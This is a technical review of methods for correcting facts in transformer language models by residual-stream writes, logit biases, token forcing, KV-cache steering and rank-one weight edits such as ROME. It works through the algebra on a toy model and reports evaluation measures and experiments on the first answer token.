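# Correcting facts in transformer language models by editing activations, logits or output tokens

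## Facts, editing sites and measures of success

Language models often state facts when they continue text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a well-trained model will normally continue with "Paris". Some of what a model states is wrong, and some was right when training ended but has since gone out of date. Retraining a large model is a disproportionate way to correct one answer, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. One approach, known as model editing or knowledge editing, permanently changes the model's parameters. Another leaves the parameters as they are and intervenes while the model runs, changing its internal state, the scores it assigns to candidate words, or the words themselves.

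In this literature, a fact is nearly always a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. The running example here changes Paris to Rome. A false target is useful because if the model outputs "Rome", the output almost certainly comes from the edit rather than the training data.

### One question through a transformer

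The models are decoder-only transformers, the design used in the GPT and Llama families. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of a few characters. Suppose every word here is a single token, which gives eight tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far, so a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

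*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions. Editing the stream can therefore change the input to every later part of the model.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, both described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The attention block moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position and each earlier one, and the match determines how much of each position's value vector it adds to the current stream. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Its first matrix responds to patterns in the stream, and its second adds a vector for each pattern present.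 Both blocks work from a rescaled copy of the stream, which matters when someone adds a large vector to the stream.

Each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The position of "Tower" can use "The" and "Eiffel" but not "city". Only the last position, at "of", has access to the whole prompt, and the model's prediction comes from there. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, turns the final state at "of" into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the decoding program either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

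Suppose the chosen token is "Paris". It becomes the ninth position, and the model runs again to predict the tenth. The model does not recompute the first eight positions, because their keys and values are stored in the key-value cache, and attention at the ninth position reads them from there. Only the cache and the chosen token carry information from one step to the next, so they determine how long the effect of an intervention lasts.

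### Where the corrections act

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) draws a model's computation as a grid of internal states, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so an eight-token prompt gives a grid of 256 cells, each holding a residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers. The site of an intervention on the internal state is the layer and token position at which it acts.

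A residual write adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen site, or replaces the value there. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector that favours "Rome" at the position of "of", just after layer 20. Layers 21 to 32 then compute from the altered stream, which changes the logits. The edit can also affect tokens after the first answer token, because these layers compute their keys and values at "of" from the altered stream, and the cache keeps them for every later step. A write after layer 32 doesn't change the cached keys and values, because no attention block follows it. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) adds that editing the last prompt position once is a different intervention from editing each new position as the text grows, even when the vector is the same.

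A logit bias adds a number to the logit of a chosen token at one generation step, after the unembedding. The next token is then selected as usual, so with a small bias towards "Rome", the output may still be "Paris". The bias doesn't change the internal state or the cache at that step, so it can influence the rest of the text only through the selected token.

Token forcing does away with the contest. The operator fixes "Rome" as the ninth token regardless of the scores, and the model continues from it. Getting that token right is then no evidence about the model at all. Many answers span several tokens, however, and forcing only the opening one leaves the model to complete the name. (Teacher forcing is something else, a way of scoring in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens before measuring each answer token.)

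A weight edit works inside the same grid but lasts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, comes close to a residual write. It picks one feed-forward block in a middle layer and the last token of the subject, here "Tower". It averages the block's internal activation at that token over several short contexts to get a pattern that represents the subject. It then searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Rome" when the block emits it at that token, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a". This vector works as a temporary write, and no parameters have changed yet. Finally, ROME changes the block's second matrix so that the pattern produces this vector, while disturbing what other patterns produce as little as possible. Every later prompt passes through the changed matrix, whether or not it mentions the Eiffel Tower.

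Stating the fact in the prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in Rome") adds positions to the grid, which attention at later positions may or may not use. It does not change the parameters or edit any chosen site, so it requires only a text interface. A logit bias requires access to the token scores, a residual write requires hooks into the running computation, and a weight edit requires access to the parameters.

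A run-time correction must apply only to relevant queries, because a constant bias towards "Rome" would also make the model place the Louvre there. A gate is a test that decides whether an intervention applies to the current query. SERAC, one of the methods compared in *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses a trained classifier as its gate. The classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of any edit in a stored list, and if none matches, the original model answers. ROME has no separate gate and relies on the stored pattern being specific to the subject.

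By 2021, researchers had trained auxiliary networks to predict the weight changes for an edit, and Geva and colleagues had described feed-forward blocks as key-value memories. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which used interventions on activations to find where the model recalls a fact, then edited the weights there to test the finding. MEMIT later extended the method to many facts at once. Activation methods aimed at factual accuracy followed from 2023, although research on controllable generation had already steered frozen models through their activations for other purposes. Huang's review assigns 48 of its 116 works to internal states and dates 29 of those to 2026, but it deliberately leans towards activation steering.

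### What counts as success

Once somebody has changed Paris to Rome, these are the kinds of question that show how well it went:

| Measure | Example question | Answer that counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Generality | Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |
| Portability | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |

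Efficacy, which Yao and colleagues call reliability, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generality is how often it gives the new answer to paraphrases of that question. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is how far answers to unrelated questions stay unchanged. The Louvre item is a neighbour question. It has the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject, so its answer should not change. Portability is how often the model correctly answers questions whose answers follow from the new fact.

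Papers often use the same name for measures they define differently. For locality, Yao and colleagues count the unrelated answers that match the unedited model's, whether or not they are correct. *EAMET* (2025), which presents a method for editing many facts together, counts the correct answers. If a model put the Louvre in Lyon both before and after an unrelated edit, that answer would count under Yao's definition but not under EAMET's. Portability is defined even more loosely. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an edit that changes the current US President, after which the President's party may also have to change. Yao and colleagues also include questions that use an alias for the subject, which others might regard as paraphrase, and questions that reverse the relation by giving the object and asking for the subject.

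Four datasets supply most of the questions.

Meng and colleagues built **CounterFact** to test ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to install, two paraphrases, and ten neighbour prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true. An edit succeeds when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. A neighbour prompt passes when the old object remains more probable than the new one.

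**zsRE** comes from a reading task, zero-shot relation extraction. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to turn relations into question templates such as "What did x do for a living?" and paired the questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Meng and colleagues use a version for editing in which each item has a fact, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact, and the edited model has to rank the right answer first.

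*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced **PopQA**, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata knowledge base. The questions cover 16 relation types, and Wikipedia page views measure how well known each subject is. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a question about George Rankin's occupation (politician). An answer is correct if any part of it exactly matches one of the accepted answers.

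**MQuAKE** (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests portability with questions that chain two to four facts. One item changes the creator of WALL-E to James Watt and moves Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. Each item words the question in three ways, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly.

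Some of these rules are lenient. On CounterFact, an edit can succeed even if a third token outranks both the old object and the new one, so the model may never write the new answer. EAMET's efficacy measure requires the new answer to rank first. The unrelated fact in zsRE can be about anything, but an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects, so CounterFact includes neighbour prompts. A single MQuAKE score does not show which step of a multi-hop question failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately.

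### Three tasks, with and without the answer

"Correcting a fact" covers at least three tasks. CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE test one of them, installing a new or counterfactual fact. The target comes from outside the model, and on CounterFact it is false by design, so a successful edit makes the model output a falsehood. A smaller part of MQuAKE, with 1,868 items, uses real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata.

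A different task is to elicit a fact that the model encodes but does not output. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) study cases in which the first token of the correct answer can be decoded from the residual stream at intermediate layers, where it ranks above decoys taken from other answers to the same kind of question, but the model outputs a different token. They avoid calling this knowledge because reasonable tests give different results about which facts are available to a model. Their experiments use PopQA, which contains no edits and whose answers are meant to be true.

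The remaining task is to make the answer follow a supplied text. In Huang's example, a passage naming the previous holder of an office is paired with a question about who holds it today. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but gives an outdated answer. Context-aware decoding favours tokens that gain probability when the passage is present, so it can also favour a wrong date if the passage contains one. "Rome" may therefore be the right output when the task is to install the counterfactual or to report a guidebook's mistaken claim, but it is an error when the task is to recover what the model learned about the Eiffel Tower.

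On any task, it matters a great deal whether the intervention is given the answer. At the first decoding step, Ruscio and Thompson's main edit takes the part of the final state that supports the correct token and sets it to the level typical of the model's own successes, which requires knowing the correct token. A bias towards "Rome" also requires knowing the answer. So does the cue in a separate paper with the same main title as theirs, *On the Tip of the Tongue: First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe of Recall Failures in LLMs* (2026), where the experimenters supply the answer's first token. Such interventions can enforce a correction that somebody already has or help diagnose where recall fails, but they cannot be used to find out what is true. A program that prints the stored answer could do as well on efficacy, so the other three measures and the text the model writes next are more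 informative.

Answer-blind interventions work without the correct answer. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the output of selected attention heads along directions associated with true statements. DoLa chooses the next token by contrasting the final layer's token scores with those an earlier layer would give. Both need some preparation on other data. ITI fits probes, and DoLa's published protocol uses validation questions to select a range of layers. Because neither method has the answers to fresh questions, any improvement in accuracy on them must come from something the model already encodes or from a better way of guessing.

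Some edits depend on knowing the correct answer even though they don't insert it directly. Ruscio and Thompson also copy activations from a wording of a question that the model answers correctly into another wording that it gets wrong. They don't give the second run the correct token, but they chose the first run because it had produced the right answer, which a user without an answer key could not have done.

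## What the arithmetic of the forward pass predicts

Some of the differences between the three corrections follow from algebra and need no experiment. If h is the final state after normalisation and w_v is the unembedding row of token v, the logit of v is the dot product z_v = w_v · h. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The odds of one token against another therefore depend only on the gap between their two logits:

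p(v) / p(w) = exp(z_v − z_w)

A toy model with three tokens and a state of two numbers is enough to compare the interventions. The model wrongly predicts "Rome" as the city of the Eiffel Tower, and the correction is "Paris". The unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1.2, 1.6) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "the", and the state is (1, 2). The logits are then 2, 4.4 and 2, which gives "Rome" a probability of 84.6% and the other two 7.7% each.

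### A bias on one token

Adding a bias b to the logit of v widens its gap to every other token by b, so its odds against each of them grow by a factor of exp(b). The gaps among the other tokens stay the same, and so do their odds. If v had probability p before, it now has

p · exp(b) / (1 − p + p · exp(b))

Adding a bias of 3 to the logit for "Paris" multiplies its odds by about 20. The logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "the" become 5, 4.4 and 2, and their probabilities become 62.6%, 34.3% and 3.1%. "Rome" is still 11 times as likely as "the".

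Greedy decoding changes the answer to "Paris" only if the bias exceeds the gap of 2.4. With random sampling, a bias of 3 still produces "Rome" in about a third of runs. A bias of 10 raises the probability of "Paris" to 99.9%, and as the bias b grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, which is token forcing. A bias that large at every step would make the model write "Paris" repeatedly, so the decoding program has to remove it after the first step.

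Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, therefore subtracts the mean from each set of logits before comparing layers, which removes an offset that varies from layer to layer. A rise in one token's raw logit is hard to interpret without knowing how the other logits changed.

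### A write to the final state

Adding a vector d to the final normalised state adds w_v · d to the logit of each token v, where w_v is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The edit therefore changes the logit of every token whose row is not orthogonal to d.

The obvious way to favour "Paris" is to add a vector to the state along the "Paris" row. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson split a token's logit into two factors, the projection of the state onto the direction of the token's row and the length of that row. The length is fixed, so the edit can change only the projection. But it also raises the logits of other tokens whose rows point in similar directions. In the toy model, the rows of "Paris" and "Rome" both have length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Each unit added along the "Paris" direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and that of "Rome"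 by 1.2, so the gap changes by only 0.8. Matching the shift of 3 that the bias gave requires a vector of length 3.75, which makes the logits 9.5, 8.9 and 2.

| Intervention | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 4.4, 2 | 7.7%, 84.6%, 7.7% |
| Bias of 3 on "Paris" | 5, 4.4, 2 | 62.6%, 34.3%, 3.1% |
| Write of length 3.75 along the "Paris" row | 9.5, 8.9, 2 | 64.5%, 35.4%, 0.04% |
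| Write of length 1.68 along the "Paris" row minus the "Rome" row | 3.5, 2.9, 0.5 | 62.6%, 34.3%, 3.1% |

The bias and the first write produce the same odds of "Paris" against "Rome", about 1.8 to 1, but they have very different effects on "the". The write raises the logit of "Rome" by 4.5, which increases the odds of "Rome" against "the" from 11 to 1 to about 990 to 1. The probability of "the" falls to about 1 in 2,800. In a real model, the write would change every token's logit according to how far its row points in the same direction as the row for "Paris". Because the write also raises the logit of the original wrong token, Ruscio and Thompson can calculate before an edit whether that token will stay ahead of the right one.

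The vector in the last row of the table, (0.75, −1.5), points along the difference between the Paris and Rome rows and is the shortest write that moves the Paris–Rome gap by 3. It leaves all three logits 1.5 below their values under the bias, so the probabilities are identical. This exact match depends on the toy model's small size. Three tokens have only two independent gaps, and a state of two numbers can match both. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has tens of thousands of independent gaps, and a state of 4,096 numbers generally cannot match them all. In a large model, a write along the difference direction is still the shortest way to move one gap, but it also changes the logit of any other token whose row overlaps with that direction.

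### Writing before the normalisation

Most activation methods write to the residual stream itself, before the final normalisation. Llama-type models divide the stream r by its root-mean-square size, s(r), and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain (GPT-2 also subtracts the mean first). With g for the gains, a write d just before this step gives

h′ = [s(r) / s(r + d)] · h + g · d / s(r + d)

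where g multiplies d coordinate by coordinate. The second term is the write at a new scale. The first is everything the stream already held, and it shrinks whenever the write makes the stream larger. No choice of direction prevents this, although a write that happens to leave the size of the stream unchanged avoids it.

Suppose the toy model's normalisation rescales every vector to the length of (1, 2), which is 2.24, and the experimenter applies the write of 3.75 just before it. The write moves the stream from (1, 2) to (4.75, 2), and normalisation shrinks that to (2.06, 0.87). The second coordinate loses more than half its value, even though the write added nothing to it. The logits are now 4.12, 3.86 and 0.87, so "Paris" leads by 0.26, compared with 0.6 when the same write came after normalisation, and has a probability of 55%. Lengthening the write raises that probability by less and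 less. The normalised state approaches (2.24, 0), and the probability of "Paris" never exceeds 85%.

Measured curves have a similar shape. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied several interventions at increasing strengths to a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured the difference in log-probability between an answer expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite. The difference grew roughly linearly for small interventions, then the curve bent and flattened. Normalisation alone would produce a plateau like this. Xu and colleagues instead propose that large writes push the state out of the region that training populated, so that later layers can no longer decode it reliably. Both may contribute, and the curves do not separate them. The concepts tested were traits such as psychopathy and power-seeking, so it is a guess that a write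 carrying a fact would follow the same curve.

The normalisation is also easy to apply twice by mistake. Common software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and Ruscio and Thompson normalised it again in an earlier version of their paper. On 50 records per model, the most likely token calculated from the doubly normalised state matched the model's own in 16–88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% when the state was normalised once.

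### A write at a middle layer

Every layer adds its output to the stream, so a write after layer ℓ reaches the last layer, L, by two routes. The vector d itself stays in the sum. In addition, every later block now has a different input and may produce a different output:

r′_L = r_L + d + (changes in the outputs of layers ℓ+1 to L)

Only d is known before the model runs. The changes pass through attention, activation functions and a new normalisation in each layer, so calculating them generally requires running the model.

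The later layers can undo a write. Suppose a later feed-forward block in the toy model reads the first coordinate and subtracts whatever exceeds 2. A write of length 1 takes that coordinate from 1 to 2 and survives whole. A write of 3.75 takes it to 4.75, the block subtracts 2.75, and the net effect is 1 again. A different block might amplify the write instead. (The method in *CoRect* (2026) looks for feed-forward blocks whose output counts against the target token and cancels that part.)

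*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) approximates the effect of a small write on the output of the gated feed-forward block used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The block applies two linear maps to its input, passes one result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two together coordinate by coordinate. By the product rule, a small write changes the output by one term for each map, plus an error that grows with the square of the write's length. Chaining such approximations through all the later layers gives a matrix J, so a write d changes the last layer's output by roughly J times d.

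J depends on the prompt because the slopes of those functions depend on the state at which they are evaluated. The same vector can therefore favour "Paris" strongly after one wording of the question and weakly after another. Overturning a wrong answer that leads by several logits can also take a large write, and the approximation may fail there because the terms it neglects grow fastest when the write is large.

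### What later tokens can read

The arithmetic so far covers one prediction. Editing the activation at "of" after layer 20 can also affect later tokens, because they attend to the keys and values that layers 21 to 32 compute at that position.

How much of this a later token picks up depends on attention. An attention head weights each earlier position in proportion to exp(q · k / √D), where q is the query of the later token, k is the key of the earlier position, and D is the length of these vectors. If the write changes the key at "of" by Δk, the weight on "of" relative to any position with an unchanged key changes by a factor of exp(q · Δk / √D). A logit bias changes the odds between tokens in the same way. The altered value at "of" adds to the head's output in proportion to its weight, so if the heads at the later position give "of" almost no weight, the write has almost no effect even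 though it is still in the cache.

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe this spread as vertical (up through the layers) and horizontal (into future tokens). They argue that an edit repeated at every step can build up until it damages the text. Their method changes the cached keys and values once, at one position, after the model has processed the prompt. Those entries pass through no further layers, so the change cannot compound in the same way.

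By the time the cache holds the entries for the last prompt token, the model has already computed the logits for the first answer token, so editing the cache then cannot change those logits. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, and edit the cache at the position before it.

Changing the cache at one position was enough to affect long passages of reasoning. With cache steering, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. With ordinary activation steering, it was 74.2%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.2% with cache steering. The steering vectors encouraged step-by-step reasoning and didn't encode a particular fact, so these results show only that a change in the cache can affect later tokens.

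*Knowledge Packs* (2026) limits its steering to cached values. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, and the paper argues that this makes adding vectors to keys destructive. Belitsky and colleagues add vectors to both keys and values, so steering through keys still seems workable, at least for changes in reasoning style.

A logit bias does not change the cache and affects later text only through the token chosen. A bias of 2 raises the logit of "Paris" to 4, which is still below the 4.4 of "Rome", so greedy decoding produces the same text as it would without the bias. If the bias does lead to "Paris" being chosen, the rest of the text, including any remaining tokens of a longer answer, has the same probabilities as if the model had chosen "Paris" without the bias. The same is true of a write to the final normalised state.

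Forcing reaches more layers than the write at "of", which changed keys and values in only the upper 12. The forced "Paris" enters the model as the ninth input token and passes through every layer, so all 32 layers of a Llama-type model store keys and values for it. But forcing has the same limit, because it leaves the keys and values at "of" unchanged, including anything in them that favoured "Rome". Later tokens can attend to both positions, and the algebra does not determine which will influence them more.

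### A rank-one weight edit as a gated write

Part of the difference between weight edits and activation edits is notation. A linear layer turns an input x into Wx + b. Xu and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector to the output is the same as changing b, while changing W adds ΔWx, which varies with the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) lists adding the same vector at every token position as a limitation of steering vectors.

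A rank-one weight edit has a fixed direction and a variable amount. Let W be the second matrix of a feed-forward block, and let k be the block's internal activation, its key, at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". Choose any vector u with uᵀk different from zero, and set

ΔW = d uᵀ / (uᵀk)

For any activation x, the edited block then produces

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + d · (uᵀx) / (uᵀk)

When x equals k at a position, the fraction is 1 and the edit adds exactly d to the residual stream there, as a residual write of d at the same site would. (Gemma 3 normalises the block's output before adding it to the stream, so the equivalent write has to go in before that step.) When x is at right angles to u, the edit adds nothing. If this holds at every other position in the prompt, the edit and the write give the same logits and the same cache. Otherwise the other positions also receive some of d, and the results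 can differ.

The fraction is therefore a graded gate. A partly similar activation lets through part of d, and the fraction can also exceed 1 or be negative. Unlike a write at one chosen site, the edit applies at every position of every prompt, with its strength set by the fraction.

ROME is one choice of d and u. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that maps a large set of old keys K to old values V with the least total squared error. They look for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps this error as small as possible while sending the new key k exactly to the new output v. Adding the requirement with a Lagrange multiplier Λ and setting the derivative to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. The old matrix satisfied WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, and subtracting this leaves

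(Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λkᵀ

Meng and colleagues change the weights by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ, which they estimate from Wikipedia text. So u is C⁻¹k, and d is v − Wk, the desired output minus the block's current output.

The factor C⁻¹ makes the gate more selective. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is large for many famous buildings and the second is specific to the Eiffel Tower. The tower's key is (2, 1) and the Louvre's is (2, 0). With u equal to k, the Louvre gets 4/5 of the write, which could easily change the model's answer for the Louvre to "Rome" as well. Suppose also that C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first coordinate is so often active. Then u is (0.2, 1), and the Louvre's share falls to 0.4/1.4, or 29%. Whether that is still enough to change the answer depends on how large a lead "Paris" had over "Rome" for the Louvre.

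The gate depends on how closely the activation in a real prompt matches the key, and the match is only approximate because ROME averages the key over 50 random prefixes of two to ten tokens. The formula also divides by uᵀk, which can be close to zero if u is computed from one version of the key and the denominator uses another. The update then becomes enormous. ROME's original code mixed two versions of the key, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces some ruinous single edits to this. In the cases where GPT-2 XL collapsed, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, reached about 26,000. With the averaged key used throughout, the worst value in the same cases was 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also tried using only the key from the original prompt throughout. Efficacy rose and performance on paraphrases fell, as one would expect from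 a narrower gate.

Stating a fact in the prompt is also equivalent to a weight change of this form. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) compare the attention output at one token with and without a piece of context. Let a be the output without the context and δ what the context adds to it. Adding (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖² to the first feed-forward matrix W gives the block the same result without the context as it had with it. In a model with a residual stream, a vector has to be added too. This is the formula above with a as both u and k, and it is the smallest matrix change that has this effect. Each token needs a different change.

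In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) fitted a single lasting weight change to many such updates. With a change fitted to 32 invented pairs of items, Gemma 3 1B recalled 91% of them without the prompt, compared with 100% with it. On naming capitals, accuracy was 47.6% with the change and 79.0% with the prompt. Accuracy on the invented pairs also fell considerably when the questions used a different template. Evidently, one fixed edit may not work for all tokens even when each token has an exactly equivalent update of its own.

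Larger weight changes are sums of gated writes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model with few trainable parameters, trains a weight change of small rank r. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) breaks this change into r terms. Each term adds one direction to the output, with a strength set by how well the input matches a second direction. The total could therefore point a different way for every token. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that the direction hardly varied in adapters they had trained on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They compared the vectors a rank-64 adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all these vectors lay along one line.

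*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the connection in the other direction, deriving steering vectors from LoRA adapters and bounding the error. A fixed vector can only approximate an adapter because the adapter's contribution depends on its input.

Even a write that varies with the input cannot reproduce every weight edit. Adila and colleagues consider a block that outputs x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is the feed-forward contribution. A weight edit inside the block changes only F(x), but a linear write after the block acts on the sum, so it generally cannot change one part without the other. For a single input, a write can still match the weight edit, because the change in the output is just a vector. Over many inputs, the two can express different functions.

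### What the algebra leaves open

Suppose a vector written into the residual stream at "Tower" makes the model answer "Rome". Attention may have carried the vector to the last position, where it raised the logit of "Rome" directly. Or the later layers may have used it as they would any other property of the tower, in which case the model should also place the tower in Italy. Both routes can produce the same first token, and ROME's search for its output vector does not distinguish between them because it does not test what follows from the new fact. If a residual write and a rank-one edit add the same vector d at the same place and change nothing else, their effects on the later layers are also the same.

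Some written vectors do seem to work like facts. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that they added only at the tokens of a codename such as "City 12345", using questions about distances and directions to other cities. When tested on the city's real name and further facts about it, the vectors did at least as well as the LoRA adapters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of the city which its later layers could use, and that training found a way to reach it. The formulas above would not have picked out these vectors. They bore very little resemblance to the natural candidate, the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the codename, although that difference also worked in early layers. Vectors from different training runs did not much resemble one another either.

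## Experiments on the first token of the answer

The algebra gives the effect of a write on the logits, but not how large a write is needed to correct a real model's mistakes or which parts of the network could supply it. Ruscio and Thompson's *On the Tip of the Tongue* measured both on PopQA questions, mostly by looking at the first token of the answer.

### Setting the support for the correct token

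The experiments covered eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each tested on 500 questions. Every prompt began with three solved examples, and at least 96% of each model's fully correct answers then began with an accepted token. Without the examples, several models often started with a word or two of introduction, so the first token was not part of the answer.

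For each question, the target is the first token of the first accepted answer. Its strongest rival is the highest-scoring other token that contains a letter or digit. The selection margin is the difference between their logits:

M = z_a − z_b

where a is the target and b the rival. A question counts as a failure if the target does not come first, and the models failed on 358 to 426 of the 500. This count is slightly too harsh. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 24 of the 358 failures began with the first token of another accepted name for the answer.

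The main edit acts on the final normalised state. The support for the target, π, is the projection of this state onto u_a, the direction of the target's unembedding row. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson calculated the median support T over the questions it had answered correctly (57 to 124 per model). On each question the model had failed, they added (T − π)u_a to the state, which sets the support to exactly T.

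This put the target first in 83.0–92.2% of failures, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length did so in 0.0–0.6%, so merely disturbing the state does not explain the result. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the eight models for the median and two other settings.

| Edit | Lower quartile of successes | Median of successes | Upper quartile of successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
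| Set the support for the target | 31.9–81.7% | 83.0–92.2% | 94.4–98.4% |
| Set the support for the rival | 3.8–10.1% | 2.6–7.6% | 0.5–3.8% |
| Set both | 44.0–92.0% | 85.6–96.7% | 93.5–99.7% |
| Random vector of the same length as the target edit | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.8% |

Recovery depended heavily on the setting, rising in Llama-3.2-1B from 31.9% at the lower quartile to 96.5% at the upper quartile. Almost any token will rank first after a large enough write along its own row, so the high rates on the right of the table are not very informative. The median result is more informative because the model often produces that much support on its own.

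Setting only the rival's support to the median for rivals in cases where the model succeeded recovered just 2.6–7.6% of failures. If the target ranks tenth, lowering the top token still leaves eight tokens ahead of it. This version of the edit could also raise a rival whose support was already below the median.

### Predicting which edits will fail

The excess, in Ruscio and Thompson's terms, is the rival's lead over the target after the edit:

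e = z_b + (T − π)(u_a · w_b) − T‖w_a‖

The first term is the rival's logit before the edit. The second is the amount the edit adds, which depends on how far the rival's row w_b points along u_a. Their sum is the rival's new logit. The last term is the target's new logit, which is its new support T multiplied by the length of its row.

In the toy model from the previous section, the support for "Paris" is 1 and its row has length 2. "Rome" has a logit of 4.4 and gains 1.2 for every unit added along the "Paris" direction. Setting the support to 3 raises the logit of "Rome" to 6.8 and that of "Paris" to 6, so the excess is 0.8 and the edit fails. Setting it to 5 raises them to 9.2 and 10, so the edit succeeds.

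The excess was positive in 7.3–16.4% of failures, and the edit recovered none of them. The algebra guarantees this result, so it mainly confirms that the code implemented the formula. The edit can also fail when the excess is zero or negative, because a third token may rank first or the target may tie. This happened at most four times per model, so the original rival was nearly always the obstacle when the edit failed.

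In five newer base models from the Qwen3 family, the rival stayed ahead more often:

| Qwen3 model | Target edit succeeds | Excess is positive | Target edit plus lowering the rival succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 47.0% | 50.7% | 67.3% |
| 1.7B | 56.9% | 42.8% | 67.6% |
| 4B | 75.1% | 24.4% | 83.8% |
| 8B | 73.2% | 26.3% | 77.6% |
| 14B | 85.4% | 14.3% | 91.5% |

Larger models generally did better, although the 8B model did slightly worse than the 4B model. For these runs, Ruscio and Thompson changed the rival edit so that it could only lower the rival. Adding this edit raised recovery by 4.4 to 20.3 percentage points.

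An earlier version of the paper, which mistakenly normalised the final state twice, reported that setting the target's support almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. The corrected success rate is 90.7%. The paper also withdraws its division of models into those that lacked support for the answer and those in which a strong rival was the problem. The prompts and the selection of questions also changed, so the extraction error may not account for the whole difference.

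### What a successful edit says about the error

The experiment shows that a write at one step is usually enough to make the model select the correct token, if the experimenter supplies that token and gives it an ordinary amount of support in the final state. It doesn't show where the error arose, or how to correct a model when the answer isn't known. The token's support could be weak because the model never learned the fact or failed to retrieve it, or because a later layer suppressed it.

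A high recovery rate isn't evidence that the model encoded the fact either, because the formula works for whatever token one supplies. Ruscio and Thompson tested for such evidence separately, by trying to decode the target from states between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They used three decoders:

- the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier state;
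- a linear map, fitted on other questions, from each earlier state to the final one;
- a probe trained to tell correct tokens from other answers to the same kind of question.

A failure counted as readable if the target scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight such answers. The logit lens made 23–42% of failures readable, the linear map 33–43% and the probe 27–31%. With a probe trained on random labels, 10–15% were still readable. The readable failures often differed between decoders, and only 10–16% were readable with all three.

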